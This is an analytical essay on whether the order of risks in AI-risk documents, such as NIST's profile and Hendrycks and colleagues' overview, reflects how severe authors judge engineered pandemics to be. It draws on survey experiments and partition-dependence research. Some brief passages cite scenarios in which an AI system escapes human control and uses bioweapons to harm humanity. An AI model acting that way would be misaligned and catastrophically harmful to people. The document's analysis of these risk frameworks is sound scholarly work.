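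If NIST had listed the four weapon types separately, readers could have counted the actions for biology alone. The alphabetical order would also have looked strange, because in a list of fifteen categories, "Biological" would come first, "Chemical" second, and "Nuclear" twelfth, just before obscene content. Few readers would think that position reflected how serious NIST considers the risk from nuclear weapons.

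### The revision of the framework

NIST is revising the 2023 framework that the profile accompanies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This was one of more than 25 actions in the plan that name NIST directly, by the agency's own count (NIST, 2026).

The revision was still unfinished in the second half of 2026. In a notice on *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST repeats the White House's instruction and says it is revising the framework. The framework also remains on NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency has since renamed and last updated on September 30, 2026. Beneath it, the page lists a concept note, released in April 2026, for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure such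 as power and water systems.

The instruction therefore affects which harms NIST discusses, but it doesn't require NIST to remove CBRN, and it doesn't mention the generative AI profile. If NIST later applied the instruction to the profile, the categories most likely to be affected would be Information Integrity, Harmful Bias and Environmental Impacts, although each covers more than the White House's wording does.

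If NIST went further than the instruction and deleted all three categories, along with the 45 actions tagged only with them, CBRN would still be first alphabetically. Its share of the actions would rise from 31 of 212 (15%) to 31 of 167 (19%).

NIST's caution about CBRN risk in 2024 rested on studies of uplift, which in discussions of weapons means how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools available without it. Better studies could lead the agency to a very different conclusion, even if CBRN kept its place on the list. On November 24, 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for AI. Comments are due by February 22, 2027.

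## The case for putting engineered pandemics first

NIST's profile lists CBRN weapons first because its list is alphabetical. The 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues is not in alphabetical order. Its four main parts cover malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, in that order, and bioterrorism is the first hazard under malicious use. Unlike NIST, Hendrycks and colleagues argue at length for fearing engineered pandemics in particular.

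"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" introduces malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The attack was chemical, not biological, and its toll fell far short of the cult's aim of bringing about the end of the world. But it shows that some organized groups want mass death. Whether AI could help such a group succeed depends on four premises, one mainly about likelihood and three mainly about severity.

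### Engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones

Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's toll at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today. The 200 million figure is at the high end of historical estimates, but a much lower one would still support the argument, since the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophic harm is a million deaths. People who engineer a pathogen could try to make it deadlier or more contagious than natural ones, so an engineered pandemic might match or exceed the worst plagues in history.

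This premise is about severity and doesn't depend on AI. Fifteen countries are known to have developed biological weapons without AI in the twentieth century. AI is relevant because it might speed up the design of worse agents, and the overview's main evidence for this again comes from chemistry. In 2022, researchers redirected a drug-discovery system toward toxic molecules, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

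Hendrycks and colleagues expect that similar methods could work for pathogens. They may be right, but the experiment is only indirect evidence. It produced a list of molecules, not a weapon. Predicting whether a pathogen will spread is also much harder than predicting whether one molecule is poisonous, because spread depends on interactions among many molecules inside a living host.

### AI could give more people the ability to attack

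The second premise is about likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They expect the number to grow as biotechnology gets cheaper, and they cite a finding that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 256 in ten years. (The finding dates from 2009, so it says little about recent prices.)

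They then claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could make one. If AI assistants increase that number by orders of magnitude, the risk also rises by orders of magnitude. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected attacks per year = number of capable people × yearly chance that each one attacks

Suppose, for illustration, that each person capable of an attack has a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying one out in a given year. The world should then expect an attack about once every 330 years if there are 30,000 such people, and about once every three years if there are 3 million.

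The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the existing experts. They could be less likely to, if most of them never think of using the ability. But they could be more likely to, because years of scientific training may screen out some people who would do harm, and because the newcomers would include groups that have already tried and failed. The calculation also treats ability as all or nothing. Someone who gets excellent advice from a chatbot but can't do the laboratory work doesn't count as a newcomer, which is why trials of AI help to novices matter so much to this premise.

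Hendrycks and colleagues add that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. If several research teams each decide whether to publish a powerful biological AI system, the least cautious team decides for everyone. For example, if 20 teams each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The overview illustrates this with a short fictional story, kept vague so as not to inspire anyone. A startup shares a biological design system with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it. An extremist group that has failed for years to make a virus uses the system to design one, produce it and get around legal obstacles. The story shows how the premises fit together, but it assumes that the AI system removes every barrier the group faces, and the group would keep failing if even one remained.

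### Attackers have the advantage over defenders

A contagious pathogen can spread around the world before anyone has a defense ready. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Lockdowns earlier in the pandemic had caused a global recession but failed to prevent millions of deaths.

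Omicron is good evidence of how fast a virus can spread, but weaker evidence of what governments could do in an emergency. It was milder than earlier variants, and many governments were easing restrictions as it spread. They would probably respond much more forcefully to a virus that killed a large share of the people it infected.

In a later textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that developing a new virus might cost around $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. Governments can afford a billion dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic. Time is a harder constraint than money, because a vaccine that arrives after most people have caught the disease is of little use.

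This premise is mostly about severity, since it concerns how far an outbreak spreads after an attack. It also affects likelihood, because better defenses would stop some attacks from becoming pandemics. The advantage can change. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend ultraviolet light, better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for pathogens. Governments could have these in place before an attack, because none of them requires knowing which pathogen is coming.

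### The harm could be irreversible

Nobody can take back a contagious pathogen after its release. Society can learn from a plane crash and make the next plane safer, but it may not get a useful second chance after a pandemic that kills a large part of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues say engineered pandemics could even be an existential threat, which they define as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

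They give much less support for this stronger claim about severity. They don't trace the steps from a very deadly pandemic to extinction or permanent collapse, and the virus in their story kills "millions of people." By their figures, the Black Death was equivalent to four billion deaths today, and humanity recovered. An engineered pathogen could be worse, but how much worse it would have to be to cause extinction or permanent collapse is a separate question.

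Grey and Segerie classify the same hazard differently. They use "existential" for harms that permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential, and "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Their examples of possible future catastrophes include engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

Severe and irreversible harms also affect how much evidence people should demand before they act. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack cases, knowing most will turn out to be fine. NASA broke it in 1986 when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings about the cold. Managers had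 said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed afterward put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price was writing mainly about AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, but the rule applies equally to engineered pandemics. It is a good reason to include them in an overview even if an attack is unlikely, but not to put them first, because losing control of a very powerful AI system could be at least as disastrous and would meet the same low threshold.

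### Whether the order is a ranking

Hendrycks and colleagues explain their categories but not the order. They sort risks by cause, citing Yampolskiy's 2016 paper, which was also the starting point for the MIT team's Causal Taxonomy. Sorting by cause does not require listing intentional causes first.

The overview comes closest to a ranking when it calls AI's growing usefulness to people with bad intentions "one of the most severe threats" of the coming decades. This covers all malicious use, including propaganda and mass surveillance, and "one of" allows for other threats as severe. An appendix of frequently asked questions adds that although the public may focus on the most dramatic risks, some of the more mundane ones in the overview may be equally severe.

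Ranking the four main parts by length gives a different order. The AI race gets about twelve pages, organizational risks and rogue AIs about nine each, and malicious use, which comes first, about seven. If the authors had meant to give the gravest danger the most attention, they would have had little reason to make the first part the shortest.

More likely, Hendrycks and colleagues started with what readers would find easiest to understand. They wrote the overview for a wide audience, with stories and a simplified style, and most people already know what a terrorist is and have lived through a pandemic. Rogue AIs come last, and they describe the problems in that category as more technical than those in the other three. They don't give this as their reason for the order, but it would be a normal way to organize an introduction.

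The overview also gives a reason not to focus only on bioterrorism, the first hazard it discusses. Governments that fear bioterrorism might overreact by restricting powerful AI to a trusted few and watching everyone else closely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this could lead to entrenched totalitarian rule, which they also count as a catastrophe.

### Three documents from 2025

Three documents on catastrophe from 2025 put biology first only in part. If its earlier first place reflected a settled view that it is the gravest risk, later writers on catastrophe would tend to put it first too.

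*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, treats AI as a matter of national security and describes three threats: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. The terrorism section starts with bioterrorism, again with Aum Shinrikyo as the example, but it follows a section on strategic competition, which includes the possibility that one country uses AI to develop weapons its rivals can't deter. The order within terrorism also varies, with AI "hackers" before "virologists" in the abstract but bioterrorism before cyberattacks in the chapter.

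Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat biological weapons as special because, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, pathogens reproduce, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. They also argue that dangerous technologies that favor attackers should not spread freely, and apply this to both biology and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. That argument supports restricting access to some AI systems, but it doesn't rank biology above cyberattacks.

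Grey and Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, begin their chapter with a much wider range of harms. They describe individual harms such as biased lending and car crashes, and note that the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They then say they will concentrate on harms that might become catastrophic or existential. Most of the chapter therefore has a narrower scope than its title suggests, so it is a limited test of where biology ranks among AI harms of all kinds.

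Their first detailed section covers dangerous capabilities such as deception and autonomous replication. Misuse comes next, starting with biology, which they call one of the most concerning cases. Here too, some later topics get more space than the first. Biology and cyberattacks get about three pages each, autonomous weapons about six, and attacks on AI systems themselves about eight.

The third document, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), is the clearest about how its risks were chosen. It covers six, with CBRN first. Chin selected CBRN, cyber offense and sudden loss of control because leading AI companies typically test their models for the relevant abilities. The other three (gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk) arise differently, and Chin says people increasingly regard them as credible catastrophic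 threats.

CBRN's place in the first group therefore reflects what companies test for. They may test for it because they consider it severe, but also because biological knowledge is easier to test than, for example, an AI system's effect on relations between countries. Chin doesn't explain why CBRN comes before cyber offense, and says the work doesn't try to estimate the probability or severity of any of the risks.

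| Document | Main risk headings, in order | Where biology comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Malicious use; AI race; organizational risks; rogue AIs | First under the first heading |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Strategic competition; terrorism; loss of control | First under the second heading |
| Grey and Segerie | Dangerous capabilities; misuse; misalignment; systemic risks; risk amplifiers | First under the second heading |
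| Chin | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control (sudden, then gradual); environmental harm; geopolitical conflict | Part of the first heading |

In all four documents, detailed discussions of deliberate misuse put biology before cyberattacks, but the documents differ on whether misuse itself should come first.

This agreement is also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Dan Hendrycks is the lead author of two of the documents. Grey and Segerie rely on several of the same sources as the 2023 overview, including its sources for the figure of 30,000 people, the falling cost of gene synthesis and the drug-discovery experiment. They also repeat the overview's sentence about "one of the most severe threats" almost word for word, changing "is" to "may be."

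Biological weapons also appear under loss of control. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI system creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the result is human extinction. The consequence listed under CBRN is mass injury and loss of life. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's loss-of-control scenarios also include an escaped AI system that uses bioweapons to cripple humanity. Some of the worst biological scenarios in this literature are therefore not biological misuse, because no human attacker chooses the weapon. Treating fear of those scenarios as a rating of bioterrorism would overstate how severe the authors think bioterrorism is.

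### The objection from present harms

Critics of these documents mostly object to the focus on catastrophe itself, regardless of which catastrophe comes first. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this objection in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They criticized a 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that also produced the 2023 overview. They argued that reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while existing systems contribute to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care.

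Part of their case was that language models can't reason, which is hard to defend for the models of late 2026. But the complaint about attention doesn't depend on that claim, and critics still make it. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026) quotes a May 2026 BBC article in which Bender said that companies were pointing to the destruction of humanity and away from environmental damage and exploited workers. In September, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors how important their work is.

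*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. Critics say such talk does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate while asking to regulate themselves, letting companies frame the discussion around the future, and leading politicians to write laws for future systems.

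Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. They add that more investment could fund work on present harms as well as future ones. One of the writers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they aren't neutral, but their point about cause and effect is sound.

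Those who put engineered pandemics first also note that warnings about biological weapons are about ordinary chatbots and specialized design tools that could help a human attacker, not an all-powerful machine. The criticism that doomsayers are advertising a godlike product therefore applies less to engineered pandemics than to rogue AI, although a company can still impress investors by saying that its model matches a virologist's knowledge.

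Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two main replies. One is that society can work on both kinds of risk, just as it researches several diseases at once. The other is that present harms can grow into catastrophes, as when surveillance tools help a government become permanently totalitarian. The second reply is much weaker for biology, because fixing a present harm such as a biased hiring system would do very little to prevent an engineered pandemic. They list concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation as problems that already cause harm and could grow into a catastrophe, but they don't list bioterrorism.

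Some defenses against engineered pandemics, such as wastewater monitoring and better protective equipment, also help with natural outbreaks, which are already a problem. But natural outbreaks aren't the present harms that Hanna and Bender have in mind, and these defenses do nothing for someone wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

### Three survey experiments

Researchers can test whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

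Participants in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years or how large their impact would be.

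The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The effects of the existential headlines on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
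|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the 0.18 rise in the first study was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The best evidence for the hypothesis is the 0.42 fall in perceived impact, but that result narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

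This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, which the control group had presumably also seen. Hoes and Gilardi also describe the existential narrative as being about AI escaping human control, so their results may not apply exactly to headlines about engineered pandemics.

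The experiments can't show whether warnings of catastrophe change funding or law. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Public concern about biased hiring could stay the same while a committee moved half its AI hearings from discrimination to bioterrorism. Price thinks the conflict between the two camps is unnecessary but accepts that limited time and money force choices.

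Politicians and funders may also respond to people other than those in these surveys. Hanna and Bender complained about executives meeting the president and company reports reaching regulators, both of which can influence policy without changing public opinion. To test this version of the objection, researchers would need to compare budgets, bills and hearings from before and after the 2023 warnings. They would also need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which came out six months before the Center for AI Safety's statement.

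## Whether a place in a list expresses a judgment of severity

Three things besides views about severity could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues put biological misuse in a different place than Slattery and colleagues do. The difference is therefore not enough to show that Hendrycks and colleagues think the risk is much worse, although a reader could easily conclude that.

### Four causes of a risk's place

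A risk's place in a list may reflect a judgment of its severity, as most readers assume. But it can also result from a scope rule that excludes other risks before any ranking starts, or from a sorting convention such as alphabetical order. How finely the authors divide their categories matters too, since a risk that shares a heading with six others looks smaller than one with its own heading.

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have changed a risk's place in the list. The NIST profile lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so CBRN weapons would have come first even if everyone at NIST had considered them the least serious. Their place therefore carries no information about severity. The cause is harder to identify in the 2023 overview. If Hendrycks and colleagues had learned that an engineered pandemic would kill a tenth as many people as they feared, they might have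 moved bioterrorism down, or they might have left it first because readers find it easy to follow.

Including a risk in an overview limited to catastrophes is itself a crude judgment of severity. By including engineered pandemics, Hendrycks and colleagues committed themselves to the view that one could be catastrophic, whereas Slattery and colleagues committed themselves only to the view that misuse is possible. A risk's presence in a catastrophe-focused overview is therefore stronger evidence of severity than its presence in an all-harms catalog, though its position in either is very weak evidence.

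Writers often divide a danger into narrow categories just because that suits their purpose. But narrow categories can also reflect concern, because people who worry about a danger may study it longer and find more distinctions worth making.

### Dividing the weight evenly

Large gaps between documents can appear even if nobody has any opinion about severity. To see this, give each document 100% of a reader's concern, divide it evenly among the categories, and then divide each category's share evenly among the items it contains:

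| Document | First division | Second division | Biology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 subdomains | 7 weapon types | 1/168, or 0.6% |
| NIST profile | 12 categories | 4 weapon types | 1/48, or 2.1% |
| 2023 overview | 4 categories | 4 topics | 1/16, or 6.3% |

Biology gets about ten times as much weight in the overview as in the Repository, although the method treats every harm as equally important.

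The seven weapon types in the Repository's subdomain are malware, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives and the four parts of CBRN. The four topics under malicious use in the overview are bioterrorism, the deliberate release of dangerous AI agents, persuasive AI and the concentration of power. These counts are right, but other reasonable ways of counting give biology a different share. For example, dividing the Repository equally among its seven domains, then the malicious actors domain among its three subdomains, and then the weapons subdomain among its seven types gives biology 1/147, or about 0.7%.

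Biology's share in the other two documents depends much more on how the categories are divided. If NIST had split CBRN into four categories, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked, biology would have been one of fifteen and its share would have risen from 2.1% to 6.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss chemical weapons in their bioterrorism section, and counting those separately would cut biology's share there from 6.3% to 3.1%. With both changes, biology's share would be about twice as large in NIST's general guide as in the overview of catastrophes.

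The tenfold gap comes entirely from differences in scope and in how finely the categories are divided. The overview touches on six of the Repository's 24 subdomains. If the Repository had covered only those six, biology's share would have been 1/42, or 2.4%, four times its actual share. The remaining difference, between 2.4% and 6.3%, is a factor of about 2.6 and comes from how the overview and the Repository divide the same subject matter.

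An even split is also a useful baseline for the space each topic received. The Repository's weapons subdomain held 5% of the entries in April 2025, slightly more than the 4.2% it would hold if every subdomain had the same number. Malicious use fills about seven of the 37 pages in the overview's four main parts, or 19%, which is somewhat less than the quarter it would fill if the parts were equally long. Neither figure is about biology alone, and a share of entries isn't really comparable with a share of pages. Still, these proportions give very little support to the claim that the catalog's makers neglect weapons.

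### What a ranking by expected deaths implies

A ranking can reveal more when the authors say what they ranked by. Suppose a writer compares two harms. Harm A kills 2,000 people every year. Harm B would kill 10 million people, and the writer thinks it has some probability *p* of happening in a given year. If the writer ranks B first by expected deaths, then:

10,000,000 × *p* > 2,000, so *p* > 0.0002

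The writer must think B has a yearly chance of more than 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. We can infer the writer's belief from the rank only loosely, because the list would look the same whether the writer put the chance at 0.03% or 30%. Including more harms with known tolls would narrow the range. If the writer also ranked B below a harm that kills 20,000 people every year, the writer's estimate would have to lie between 0.02% and 0.2%.

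The inference also depends on the writer ranking by expected deaths. A writer who ranks by severity alone would put B first at any probability, because 10 million deaths are worse than 2,000. A writer who dreads large disasters, and counts each death in a large disaster as ten, would put B first at any yearly probability above 0.002%. So three writers could produce the same list while believing that B's yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

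If the document covers only harms that could kill at least a million people, it leaves out harm A. Harm B can still come first, but readers can no longer infer from its place how the writer compares it with A. The writer may think A deserves more money than B.

B is now ranked against other catastrophes, whose probabilities are also guesses. Suppose harm C would kill 2 million people. If the writer gives C a yearly chance of 0.1%, its expected toll is 2,000 deaths, and B's first place again implies a *p* above 0.02%. If the writer gives C a chance of 0.01%, the same order implies only a *p* above 0.002%. A reader who doesn't know which chance the writer gives C can't tell which applies. A document about catastrophe leaves out everyday harms, which are useful for comparison because somebody has counted their victims.

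### The car that would not start

The way a list divides risks into categories can change how likely people think each risk is. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence, and it can also affect the experts who write and rate these lists.

The classic experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as nuclear accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which the three had published two years earlier. College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

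One group of 93 students saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems." Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing causes into "all other problems." Mostly they didn't:

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
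|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | — | 7.8% |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Students who saw the first shortened tree moved only about 16% of the missing share into "other." They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the share of failures they attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

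They then repeated the test with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. "Other" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1%, but it reached only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other," well over twice the students' proportion. The exact figure is unreliable with groups this small, but the mechanics still failed to move most of the missing share into "other."

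The shortened trees resemble a catastrophe-focused overview, which also leaves out part of the field and says so. The students gave too much weight to the branches they saw, despite the warning in their instructions. A reader of the overview could make the same mistake and conclude that engineered pandemics are a bigger share of all AI risk than its authors suggested.

### Starting from an even split

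*Facts vs. Fears* attributes the result to "out of sight, out of mind," but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or find the tree credible. The last could be quite reasonable. If someone who seems to know about cars leaves the battery out of a diagram, it may be because batteries don't fail very often.

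Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. People start by giving every category the same probability, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little toward what they believe. They start at 25% each with four categories and 5% each with 20, so the number of categories affects their final answer even when the list is complete.

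In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias both when people judged separate events and when they judged ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing these questions, also showed it. Missing causes, unclear categories and a wish to please the experimenter could not fully explain the results.

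A small calculation shows why knowledge would help. It follows a model of judgment in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, in which people combine an even starting split with examples that come to mind. Suppose an expert thinks of ten possible AI disasters and one of them is biological. In a simple version of the model, the expert also starts with one imaginary example in every category:

estimate = (biological examples + 1) / (all examples + number of categories)

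If biology is one of four categories, the estimate is 2/14, or 14%. If it is one of 24, the estimate is 2/34, or 6%. An expert who thinks of 100 disasters, ten of them biological, would say 11% with four categories and 9% with 24. A tenth of each expert's examples were biological, but the number of categories changes the estimate much less for the one who thought of more examples.

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also varied with the number of categories.

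### How well the effect has held up

The wording of a question can by itself suggest different categories. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions describe the same event, but answers leaned toward one half for the first and one seventh for the second.

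The groups in their main probability tasks were small, with between 20 and 53 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans, after fixing their methods and hypotheses in advance. About half the participants saw wording that suggested two possibilities, and the others saw wording that suggested more. Ding and Feldman found these average answers:

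| Question | Two-way wording | Many-way wording | Even split in the many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Winner of a sports league | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| Best-performing stock | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| Second weather question | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| Candidate gets a job offer | 60% | 48% | 10% |

Answers to the second weather question show that the many-way wording doesn't simply make people give lower numbers. With that wording, the even split for this question is above one half, and the answers rose, as the theory predicts.

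The stock result was not statistically significant, and the sports league result was significant on only one of two tests. Ding and Feldman also found no consistent support for the original study of choices between bets. Espinosa (2025) summarizes the peer review in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* and counts one effect in line with the original estimate, seven in the same direction but smaller, and two that could be zero. Partition dependence therefore looks real, but smaller and less regular than the first experiments suggested.

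Evidence on spending is also mixed. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping the options differently changed how people divided money among beneficiaries, but less so for people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 participants on a version of another task from that paper, in which people chose candies from several bowls. They found no clear effect, although they do not dispute partition dependence in general. Ding and Feldman mention that Feldman and another colleague recently replicated the 2005 work.

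None of these experiments were about AI, so they should be applied to AI risk with some care. They are most relevant when people divide a fixed total, such as a budget or 100% of the probability. A funder who splits money among the Repository's seven domains may start with a seventh for work on malicious actors, and one who uses the overview's four categories may start with a quarter for work on malicious use. When experts score each risk separately, a high score for one doesn't require a lower score for another, so the number of risks on the list should matter less.

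The scores in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues may reflect the response format as well as the experts' judgments of severity. The experts scored each risk separately by spreading probability over five levels, so an even split would put 20% on the top level. An expert who started from an even split and adjusted too little would overstate the chance of catastrophe for every risk on the list. The risks would then look more alike than the expert believes they are, and the distortion would be greatest for those the expert knows least about. This bias would not by itself put biology above or below any other risk.

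### If authors know how readers read

Someone could accept all this and still think that first place signals severity, because writers know readers take it that way. If Hendrycks and colleagues had considered bioterrorism a lesser catastrophe, they could have moved the section or added a sentence to prevent the misunderstanding. NIST can at least point to alphabetical order. On this view, authors who don't use alphabetical order are responsible for what their chosen order suggests, even if they never explain it.

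This is a good argument, and there is evidence that people's beliefs follow prominence. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared people's estimates of deaths from 41 causes with a year of coverage in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. The correlation between the number of deaths people estimated and the number the papers reported was about 0.70. When the researchers held the true death tolls constant, it was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. This doesn't prove that the papers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already care about.

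The force of the argument depends on what authors would do if they did not think biology was the gravest risk. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 25% chance that the writers of an overview consider engineered pandemics the worst catastrophe. If they do, there is an 80% chance that they will put it first. The reader then opens the overview and finds it in first place. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the remaining assumption:

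| Chance of first place if the writers don't think it is worst | Chance that they do think so, given first place |
|---|---|
| 80% (the order follows a convention) | 25% |
| 40% (pandemics are an easy place to start) | 40% |
| 10% (the writers avoid a misleading signal) | 73% |

First place in a list is strong evidence of a severity judgment if the writers carefully avoid misleading signals, but no evidence if the order follows a convention. The overview probably falls between these cases, since its writers had a teaching reason to begin with terrorism and disease and warned that more mundane risks may be equally severe. Bioterrorism's place should therefore make a reader somewhat more confident, but not very confident, that they consider it among the worst catastrophes.

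A deliberate order can also express something other than severity. The newspaper editors chose to print more about homicide than about disease because they thought it made a better story. Presumably none of them thought that homicide killed more people than heart attacks and cancer. Writers on AI may similarly begin with the risk that is most familiar, most persuasive to politicians or easiest to act on. If they know that readers will mistake this order for a severity ranking, they have a reason to explain it, but the order still doesn't express a judgment of severity.

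### When rank is good evidence

A risk's place is good evidence of a severity judgment under fairly demanding conditions:

- The authors say that they ordered the risks by severity, and whether the word includes likelihood.
- Every harm in the comparison was eligible for the list.
- The risk has its own category, or keeps roughly the same rank when someone merges or splits the categories.
- The authors judged the risks before they arranged them, ideally with published scores that let readers see whether first and second place are far apart.

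When authors don't explain the order of their list, the next best evidence that it reflects severity is agreement between different measures. If a risk came first, got the most pages and received the most demanding recommendations, its position would be less likely to result from convention or an accident of drafting. The overview lacks this agreement, because its first main part is also its shortest.

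Agreement between documents helps too, but less so when they share authors or sources, as some of the four catastrophe documents do.

The Delphi study comes much closer to meeting the conditions than the NIST profile, the Repository or the 2023 overview, because its experts scored everyday and catastrophic harms on one published scale. It does not meet the third condition, because the experts did not score biological weapons separately.

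## How experts rate the severity of biological misuse

AI experts give the category that contains biological weapons about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When researchers ask only about a human-caused epidemic, a typical answer is 0.3% a year. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the questions cover, what counts as a catastrophe and how the researchers average the answers.

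### The 2026 Delphi study

The one-in-five figure comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, but they did not need a background in biology.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

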